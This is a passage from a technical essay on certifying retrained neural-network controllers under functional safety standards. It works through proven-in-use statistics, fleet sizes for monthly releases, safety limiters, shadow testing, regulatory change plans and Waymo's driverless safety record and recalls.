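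They also score five ways of fitting learned components into the safety standards, where lower is better. Proven in use ties for the best total because it is cheap and fairly easy, but it gets the worst possible mark for work after retraining, with the comment "relearning is not allowed". The other four approaches all permit retraining, followed by new tests or a new assessment. The scores are rough judgements, but the comment follows from the rule that only identical versions count.

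An owner could try to keep counting the old operating hours by arguing that each retraining did no harm, but that argument gets weaker with every retraining. If engineers are 95% sure of each monthly retraining, and their doubts are independent, after a year they can be only 54% sure that none of the twelve made the controller worse. To be 95% sure about the whole year, they would need to be 99.6% sure each month. For the overflow fix, engineers might justify such a figure by comparing the compiled code, but nobody can make that comparison for a network.

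### New parameters also change the plant

A controller partly determines its own inputs. For example, opening the feed valve further raises the next pressure reading. Suppose the old release kept the vessel at about 2.1 bar, and the manufacturer retrains the network to increase production. The new release runs the vessel at about 2.4 bar, a pressure the old one rarely reached. The operational profile has changed, even though the owner has changed neither the vessel nor the product.

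Replaying the old logs through the new network would not be enough to show that it is safe, because the logged pressures resulted from the old network's commands. Once the new network outputs a different valve setting, the rest of the log no longer shows how the plant would have responded.

Retraining can affect a device whose software never changes. ISO and IEC mention that AI may affect safety by changing how often a safety system has to act. Suppose the small unit beside the controller has a PFD of 0.005. Under the old release, the pressure reached 2.6 bar once in five years, so the unit would fail to act about once in 1,000 years. If the new release lets the pressure reach 2.6 bar once a month, the unit will fail to act about once in 17 years.

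The unit's record of past demands may still be good evidence of its PFD if the new pressure rises resemble the old ones. But with twelve demands a year, the unit is now in high-demand mode, where the limit is on dangerous failures per hour. It fails dangerously about 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is in the SIL 1 band, although the vessel needs SIL 2. The owner could miss this by checking only whether the unit had changed.

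### The fleet needed for monthly retraining

If the count of failure-free hours restarts with every release, the manufacturer has to collect all the evidence for each release before the next one replaces it. SIL 1 at 95% confidence requires 300,000 failure-free hours. A month has about 730 hours, so a manufacturer that releases monthly needs 300,000 / 730, or about 411, identical controllers running all month. The table gives the number of controllers needed for other release intervals, rounded up.

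| Time between releases | Controllers for SIL 1 | Controllers for SIL 2 | Controllers for SIL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1,790 | 17,900 | 179,000 |
| One month | 411 | 4,110 | 41,100 |
| Three months | 137 | 1,370 | 13,700 |
| One year | 35 | 343 | 3,430 |

A maker of domestic boilers might have 41,100 controllers in service, but a maker of pressure-vessel controllers probably doesn't. At 99% confidence, a maker that releases monthly needs about 630 controllers in service for SIL 1 and 6,300 for SIL 2. These figures also assume that engineers recognize every failure and that all sites have the same mix of inputs.

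Even a fleet large enough to accumulate 300,000 hours in a month can do so too late for the evidence to be useful. With 411 controllers, each release reaches that total on the last day of the month, just as the manufacturer replaces it, so every plant would always be running a release without enough operating evidence. With 822 controllers, the evidence would be complete by the middle of the month and useful for the other half.

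Good releases will often fail the test as well. Even if every release had a 90% chance of a failure-free month, the chance of twelve such months in a row would be only 28%.

Restarting the count can also favour a careless manufacturer. Suppose every release fails at the SIL 1 ceiling, so the 411 controllers average three dangerous failures a month. After each month with a dangerous failure, the manufacturer retrains the network and restarts the count. Each release has a 5% chance of a failure-free month, but over five years and 60 releases, there is a 95% chance that at least one has such a month. The manufacturer could then present that release as proven. Assessors should therefore disregard failure-free hours from earlier releases but still ask about their failures, which are evidence of how well the manufacturer trains its networks.

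### Controllers that learn in service

A plant operator doesn't lose twenty years of experience by attending a course. In 2020, Lohn considered whether regulators could license AI as they license operators, through tests, hours of supervised experience and continued monitoring, and called the idea promising but unlikely in the near term. He points out that human operators vary, which gives some protection against the whole workforce failing in the same way. If 411 controllers receive the same bad parameters, they will all make the same mistake when the same conditions arise, whereas some of 411 operators who take a bad course will ignore it.

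Controllers that learn separately at each site might avoid that shared mistake, but after a month the manufacturer has 411 different programs with 730 hours each. At 95% confidence, 730 hours without a failure show only that a program's failure rate is below 4.1 × 10⁻³ per hour, about 411 times the SIL 1 ceiling. If the controllers instead pool what they learn every night, they stay identical, but each version runs for only a day. The manufacturer would then need 12,500 controllers to collect enough hours for SIL 1.

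Continuous learning also breaks the assumption that the odds of failure stay constant. If the failure rate λ(t) changes over time, the chance of no failure in T hours is no longer e^(−λT). It becomes:

P(no failure) = e^(−∫λ(t)dt), with the integral running from 0 to T

A failure-free record then puts an upper bound on the average failure rate over the whole period, but it is weak evidence of the current rate. Suppose the 411 controllers pool their learning and complete a month without a dangerous failure. Their average rate for the month was below 10⁻⁵ per hour, at 95% confidence. But if something they learned on the last day raised the rate to 10⁻⁴ per hour, the fleet had a 37% chance of getting through that day without a failure. The last day's hours alone show only that the rate was below 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, at the same confidence.

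An engineer could reasonably object to treating each adjustment as a new version. The learning program itself never changes, so the parameters could be regarded as stored data and the whole controller as one program with a very large memory. Schäbe and Braband's model would allow such a memory, but it also requires a steady rate of triggered faults. Learning is supposed to change how the controller responds, which may change that rate. The objection would be much stronger if the manufacturer could show that the learning had settled and no longer affected the failure rate, but the manufacturer would then have to explain why the controller still needed to learn.

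The change may also make the controller worse while its record improves. ISO and IEC warn that continuous reinforcement can give too much weight to common data and neglect rare but critical conditions. At a well-run plant, nearly all the data come from calm operation. The controller might become slightly better at saving energy each month and slightly worse at handling a pressure surge, and its failure-free hours would keep accumulating until the next surge. A controller that learns by trial and error may also try an untested valve setting as part of its learning.

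### Technology classes in the standards

Morikawa and Matsubara found no standard with specific requirements for safety-related learned software. They cite a table in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 in which IEC does not recommend AI for correcting faults. TR 5469 followed in 2024. It is a technical report, so it contains information and advice but no requirements. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, ISO and IEC sort AI technology into three classes:

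- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** engineers can't use the existing standards, and nobody yet knows a suitable set of additional methods.

The classes apply to individual parts of a system. In the vessel's controller, the code that runs the network could be in class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in class II or III. A simple learned model can also be in class I if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters.

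ISO and IEC combine the classes with usage levels, which describe how the AI can affect a safety function. In their example scheme, an AI that performs a safety function, helps to develop one or affects one indirectly must finish training before it enters service. An AI can learn in service only if it is separated well enough that it can't affect any safety function. Elsewhere in the report they are less strict, and advise considering systems that learn in service "very carefully" before using them at the higher levels. In either case, an owner would find little support for letting the vessel's controller learn continuously.

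For planned retraining, ISO and IEC suggest agreeing in advance which events may trigger a change to the model and what engineers must do each time. They recommend an impact analysis and say that revalidating the complete system is appropriate "depending on the impact of a change". Morikawa and Matsubara would revalidate it every time. The ISO and IEC advice is more flexible, but their report gives no method for measuring the impact of new parameters and no rule for how many operating hours carry over. It mentions "proven in use" only once, where it calls extending the underlying statistics to AI "a relatively novel approach".

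Requirements are to come in a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. The first part, which contains the requirements, became a registered project on 6 May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for a second part with guidance, assigns the series to a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists. The third part will contain examples, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on its committee draft on 11 April 2026. DIN, the German standards body, states in its project notice *Artificial intelligence* that the requirements are for use together with the applicable functional safety standards.

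The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the three classes under the name "software technology classes". In the public draft of Part 1, the standard applies to class I, and to class II in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note that safety integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs such software.

The public draft of Part 3, the software part, is garbled at the same point. IEC writes that Part 3 applies to class I, then adds "software technology class II and III" after a semicolon, with no verb to show whether Part 3 applies to those classes. The draft of Part 1 also places the class definitions in clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4, while the draft of Part 3 places them in clauses 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. The numbers in Part 3 are probably right, because clause 3.2.17 in IEC's draft of Part 4 defines a way of checking software tools.

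IEC most likely meant Part 3 to match Part 1, since a class with no known methods could hardly meet the requirements. IEC's summary of the final Part 1 mentions a clarification on AI but does not list the classes, and its list of changes to Part 3 does not mention them. Anyone planning to use a class II or class III network should first check the scope clause of the published Part 3.

If the final text matches the draft of Part 1, the manufacturer of a frozen class II controller could in principle attempt Route 2S, but would still have to describe what the software is supposed to do. For the vessel, the manufacturer could at least specify the pressure range the controller must maintain and how quickly it must respond. A network that has to detect pedestrians would be much harder to specify, and ISO and IEC ask how anyone could define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair.

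## The case that experience can carry over between trained versions

The manufacturer of the vessel's learned controller wants to retrain the network every month without losing credit for earlier releases' operating hours. The manufacturer can't claim, as it could for the counter overflow, that most of the program is unchanged. The argument has to rest on something else that stays the same between releases, such as fixed code around the network or the procedure that produces each release.

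### Fixed code around a changing network

The usual proposal is to move the safety function out of the network and into a limiter, a small piece of hand-written code between the network and the feed valve. The limiter uses the pressure and its rate of rise to calculate whether the network's command could take the vessel above 2.5 bar, and closes the valve if so. The SIL applies to the limiter, which continues to accumulate operating history while the manufacturer retrains the network.

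Morikawa and Matsubara consider this the most applicable of their five approaches, although the extra hardware gives it a worse total score than proven in use. The network no longer counts as safety-related, and after retraining, engineers only have to repeat the integration test. But they must show that no single cause can defeat both parts and that a failure in one can't spread to the other. On the vessel, the limiter would need at least its own pressure sensor, because a shared one that drifted would give both parts a wrong reading.

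*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which a decision block detects an error and switches from the network to a second controller, which performs less well but has much stronger assurance. Some of the monitors in the same paper would lose their operating history at every retraining. One records patterns of activity inside the network during training and raises an alert if an unknown pattern appears in service. A retrained network has new patterns, so engineers have to rebuild this monitor. A simple check that a pressure reading is within range can stay unchanged.

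The argument is strongest if engineers can prove that the limiter acts correctly for every combination of pressure, rate of rise and valve command. No retraining could then expose a fault in it, and operating history would only have to support the assumptions behind the proof, such as how fast the valve closes. Such a proof is plausible for one pressure in one vessel. A limiter for a car would have to recognize pedestrians, so it would probably need a learned component of its own.

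Without such a proof, the limiter depends on its record. Like the small pressure unit, it may have to act more often after a retraining, and it may also face a different mix of demands. Suppose 300 controllers each needed ten interventions last year, and the limiter succeeded in all 3,000. The pressure was rising slowly in 2,970 of them and fast in 30. The manufacturer then retrains the network for higher output. Each controller now needs 100 interventions a year, and half of them are fast rises. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula for a changed mix of conditions gives these limits at 95% confidence:

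| | Old release | New release | New release, after 1,470 rig tests of fast rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions a year per controller | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Share that are fast rises | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Limiter's PFD below | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Dangerous failures per hour below | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Highest SIL supported | SIL 1 | None | None |

The limiter's code is the same in all three columns. About a day of rig tests, at one a minute, makes up for the new mix of demands, but the limiter now has ten times as many chances to fail. About 210 more tests would bring it back under the SIL 1 ceiling. Restoring the original limit on failures per hour would take about 27,000 tests in all, or nearly three weeks. That is still much quicker than collecting new operating hours. But the manufacturer has to know that the demands have changed, so the limiter should log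 the state of the plant at every intervention.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had a related problem in 2025. Its software already contained features that stop a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. At some stopped school buses with flashing red lights, the software then classified the car as being in the way, and the car drove past the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and recalled 3,067 vehicles. The comparison with a limiter is loose, because these features were there to keep traffic moving and the new prediction method may not have involved retraining. But the fault appeared only when a different part of the software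 began to trigger existing features in a new situation.

The limiting code could also change along with the controller. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) describes limiting code, called a shield, that is generated automatically from a model of the environment that includes the controller. A monitor observes how the environment and the controller behave, and new shields replace old ones during operation. This keeps the shield suited to the controller, but the manufacturer no longer has the fixed code whose operating history it wanted to use.

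### Running the new release without control

The manufacturer can also run a new release beside the old one before letting the new one control anything. Both networks receive the same live readings, but only the old one moves the valve, and the new one's commands go to a log. With 411 controllers, the new release can respond to 300,000 hours of real readings in a month without putting any vessel at risk. The manufacturer can also replay recorded readings through the new release, which is much faster.

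If the old and new releases' networks gave exactly the same commands, the plant would have behaved the same way under either, and each failure-free hour would count for both. If they sometimes differ, the new release's failure rate can be no higher than the old one's plus the rate at which disagreements begin. If disagreements begin once in 1,000 hours, they add 10⁻³ failures per hour to that upper limit, which is 100 times the SIL 1 ceiling. But a month's log would contain only about 300 disagreements, so engineers could examine each one.

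A retrained network will give a slightly different command nearly every time, so engineers have to decide how much difference to tolerate. Tolerating even small differences is risky in a feedback loop. If a new release always opened the valve 1% further than the old one, their commands would look almost identical when compared on the logged data, because the old release kept correcting the pressure while the log was recorded. If the new release controlled the valve, the pressure could settle at a level that appears nowhere in the log.

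This weakness matters much less for a protection function. A trip unit has no effect on the plant until it trips, so the readings leading up to its decision are the same whichever release is running. If the manufacturer has full recordings of 3,000 pressure surges, it can test a retrained trip unit on all of them overnight, although it would still have to test what happens after the trip.

The recordings lose much of their value if the manufacturer also used them for training, because the network may have fitted those 3,000 surges closely and still mishandle the next one. Keeping them out of training helps only for a while, because a manufacturer that retrains until a release passes all 3,000 has selected a release for those particular surges.

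For a controller in a feedback loop, engineers can add a simulator that calculates how the plant would have responded, as Waymo does. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs a candidate release through a set of simulated scenarios and scores it on collisions and serious injuries. Engineers also compare the simulated results with runs of the same software on a test track. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) reports that Waymo's predicted collision rate combines actual collisions with simulations of how recorded events could have turned out.

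The case for the new release then depends on how accurate the simulator is in states that no earlier release has reached. Simulator accuracy is probably a smaller problem for the vessel than for a car, because pressure follows known physics, while a car simulator also has to model how other drivers react to the car.

### A history for the release procedure

Each release may last only a month, but the manufacturer may collect data, train, test and approve in the same way for years. That procedure could have its own history. In the urn model, each ball is now a release, and a black ball is a dangerously bad one. After 300 good releases in a row, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 releases are bad.

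This is a version of Strigini and Povyakalo's suggestion that a series of good products from the same process can support confidence in the next one. But 300 releases take 25 years at one a month, or nearly six years at one a week. Thirty good releases, which take two and a half years at one a month, support only a claim that fewer than 1 in 10 releases are bad.

Even 300 good releases don't limit how often a bad release could fail. If 1 release in 100 fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the other 99 never fail, the average rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, which reaches the SIL 1 limit. If bad releases fail at that same rate, supporting SIL 2 would take 3,000 good releases.

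Introducing each release gradually helps to catch frequent failures. Ten controllers running a new release for a week accumulate 1,680 hours. A release that fails on average once in 1,000 hours has an 81% chance of failing at least once in that time, before the other 401 controllers receive it. A release that fails on average once in 100,000 hours would almost certainly run for the week without failing.

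The manufacturer also has to recognize which releases were bad. With only ten controllers in service, the controllers together run a release for 7,300 hours in a month. A release that fails ten times as often as SIL 1 permits still has a 48% chance of a month without a failure, so 300 releases with no failures in their month would show only that fewer than about 1 in 50 is that bad.

Waymo's school-bus fault took time to find even in a much larger fleet. The release became widespread in mid-September 2025, the first known event occurred on 22 September, and engineers identified the behaviour in October. Until then, Waymo would have counted the release as good. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November, but the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, is examining a school-bus incident that occurred in Austin eight weeks later, on 12 January 2026, and other similar incidents. If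 the investigators find the same cause, the repaired release may also have to count as bad.

The 300 releases must also be independent, and they usually aren't, because each is trained largely on the same data as the one before. If those data include no power cut during a frost, all 300 may mishandle that case, and their combined success is hardly more evidence about it than a single release's success would be.

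Finally, the procedure has to stay the same, which is hard over 25 years. Waymo's published procedure has twelve criteria on matters such as cybersecurity, predicted collision rates and behaviour near pedestrians. Favarò and colleagues call the set reasonably stable, but they also describe how new methods enter the review as background information and can later become formal criteria. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation. It has good reason to improve its checks, but an assessor who counts releases would have to decide whether each improvement starts a new series.

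Waymo carries experience over between versions. Its reviewers use data from earlier approved versions if those versions "remain behaviorally relevant and in scope". How much they rely on that data depends on how much the software has changed, so they don't have to accept or reject all of the old evidence. But the reviewers combine the twelve results by judgement, because nobody can yet add up all the risks in one figure, and Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. Outsiders therefore can't check how much a mile driven by an earlier version counts as evidence.

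Approval can come with limits. Waymo can install a release in phases, cap its total mileage, divide that mileage between cities according to how well it understands each one, or exclude conditions such as dense fog. A plant owner could similarly run a new release only below a certain pressure for its first few months.

### Approving changes in advance

American medical device law already lets a regulator approve part of such a procedure. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. For learned software, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects the plan to describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release retrained versions that follow it without applying again.

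Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, a manufacturer can't by itself certify a safety component that has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A notified body, which is an independent organization designated by a national government, must assess the component. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves in the intended way. If a notified body has approved a particular type of component, the manufacturer must report any change that may affect compliance and get additional approval.

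The regulation also assigns the manufacturer's duties to anyone who makes a "substantial modification", but the definition excludes changes that the original manufacturer foresaw or planned, so planning ahead helps under both laws. The American plan goes further because it can specify in advance which tests a retrained version must pass before release. That would suit monthly retraining better than going back to the assessor whenever a change might matter.

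Neither law gives a new version credit for an old version's operating hours. The FDA authorizes a plan based on its protocol and proposed tests, and does not require 300 good releases first. However, the EU rules could make operating history easier to assemble, because they require machines to log the safety software versions installed on them and to keep each record for five years after the upload. Missing version records are one of the main reasons plant owners struggle to make a case from past use.

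### No worse than the last release

The manufacturer could also argue that each release is probably no worse than its predecessor, and combine that belief with the old record using the mathematics of replacement by a better system. This gives a new release some credit before it has any operating hours of its own. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao et al., 2020) applies this kind of reasoning to new versions of self-driving vehicles, using partial knowledge of how the failure rates before and after a change are related. It also adapts conservative Bayesian inference to records with a few failures, which is useful because few large fleets have a perfect record.

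It is difficult to justify the belief that a retrained network is no worse than the previous version. In the winter and summer driving example of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the 90% confidence that summer is no worse is based on a count of adverse driving scenarios, which make up 14% of scenarios in winter and 9% in summer. Weather and traffic records can support such a count, but they can't show whether retraining made a network worse.

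*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. It says that a model of how reliability has improved over time may give some confidence in a new version, but it still calls for road tests of each one because the trend can reverse. For learned components, it says that using data from earlier versions is likely to be infeasible, since nobody can explain the models well enough.

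Confidence in even a well-justified belief falls with each retraining, as in the example where twelve retrainings left only 54% confidence after a year. Gradual decline is also hard to detect. If each monthly release is 5% more likely to fail than the last, the failure rate rises by 80% in a year. Engineers would need more than 2,000 failures of each version to detect a single 5% increase by counting failures, and a safety controller should never have that many.

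The manufacturer could avoid most of this by keeping the release with the longest record as a fixed reference and testing each new release against it, so that uncertainty doesn't accumulate from month to month. Waymo uses both kinds of comparison, checking whether the predicted collision rate has worsened since earlier releases and comparing it with a benchmark based on human drivers. But a fixed reference becomes less useful as the plant changes, and the tests have to include the rare conditions in which the two releases might behave differently.

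### The record of driverless fleets

The largest records from learned control software come from driverless cars, whose developers update them often. EVwire reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, and Waymo says they now drive over 4 million more each week. If they average 15 miles an hour, that adds about 270,000 hours a week, nearly as many as SIL 1 requires.

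Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared 56.7 million of these miles with human driving in eleven groups of crash types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars also had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population, according to insurance data recounted in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

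Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide a check from outside Waymo in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged which a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty.

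Teoh and colleagues break the results down by city and year, without separating software versions. They cite Teoh and Kidd (2017), who found that the Google project that became Waymo had a crash rate 64% lower than that of human drivers, and Kusano and colleagues (2024), who found that Waymo's own rate was 55% lower. Teoh and colleagues infer from the similar figures that Waymo is maintaining its level of safety as the technology develops. This is good evidence that a developer can change its software repeatedly without losing a safety advantage. The studies have the company and its way of working in common, so they support the argument from release procedures better than any claim about a particular version.

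The average mostly describes recent software, since nearly four fifths of the 50 million miles date from 2024. It can also mask a bad release, as with the school-bus fault, which caused no collisions and so would not appear in a crash rate. A single fault can also affect a whole fleet at once. In June 2026 Waymo recalled another 3,871 vehicles because their software might drive them into freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

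Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has not yet operated. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than human drivers'. In Atlanta, a later addition, Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes over 5.4 million miles. Cruise, a competitor, had to close its driverless programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. A good record at one developer is therefore weak evidence about another's procedure.

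Waymo hardly needs to carry experience over from earlier releases for common crashes. Human drivers in the study were involved in 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, or about 12 in the 8 million miles that Waymo's fleet now covers in two weeks. If a new release had six or fewer over that distance, Waymo could conclude with 95% confidence that it has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers. At Waymo's past rate, the release would have about two.

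Fatal crashes are much rarer. The human drivers had one about every 45 million miles, so a release would need 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show a lower rate at 95% confidence. That would take 34 weeks at the current pace, but Waymo began to replace the release with the school-bus fault after 11 weeks. For outcomes as rare as fatal crashes, even the operator of the largest driverless fleet has to combine evidence from different versions.

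The manufacturer of the vessel's controller could copy the first half of this approach by counting minor events. If the pressure passes 2.4 bar about 12 times a week across the fleet, two weeks would be enough to detect a software release that doubles the rate. Finding out whether a change in that rate helps predict ruptures would take much longer.
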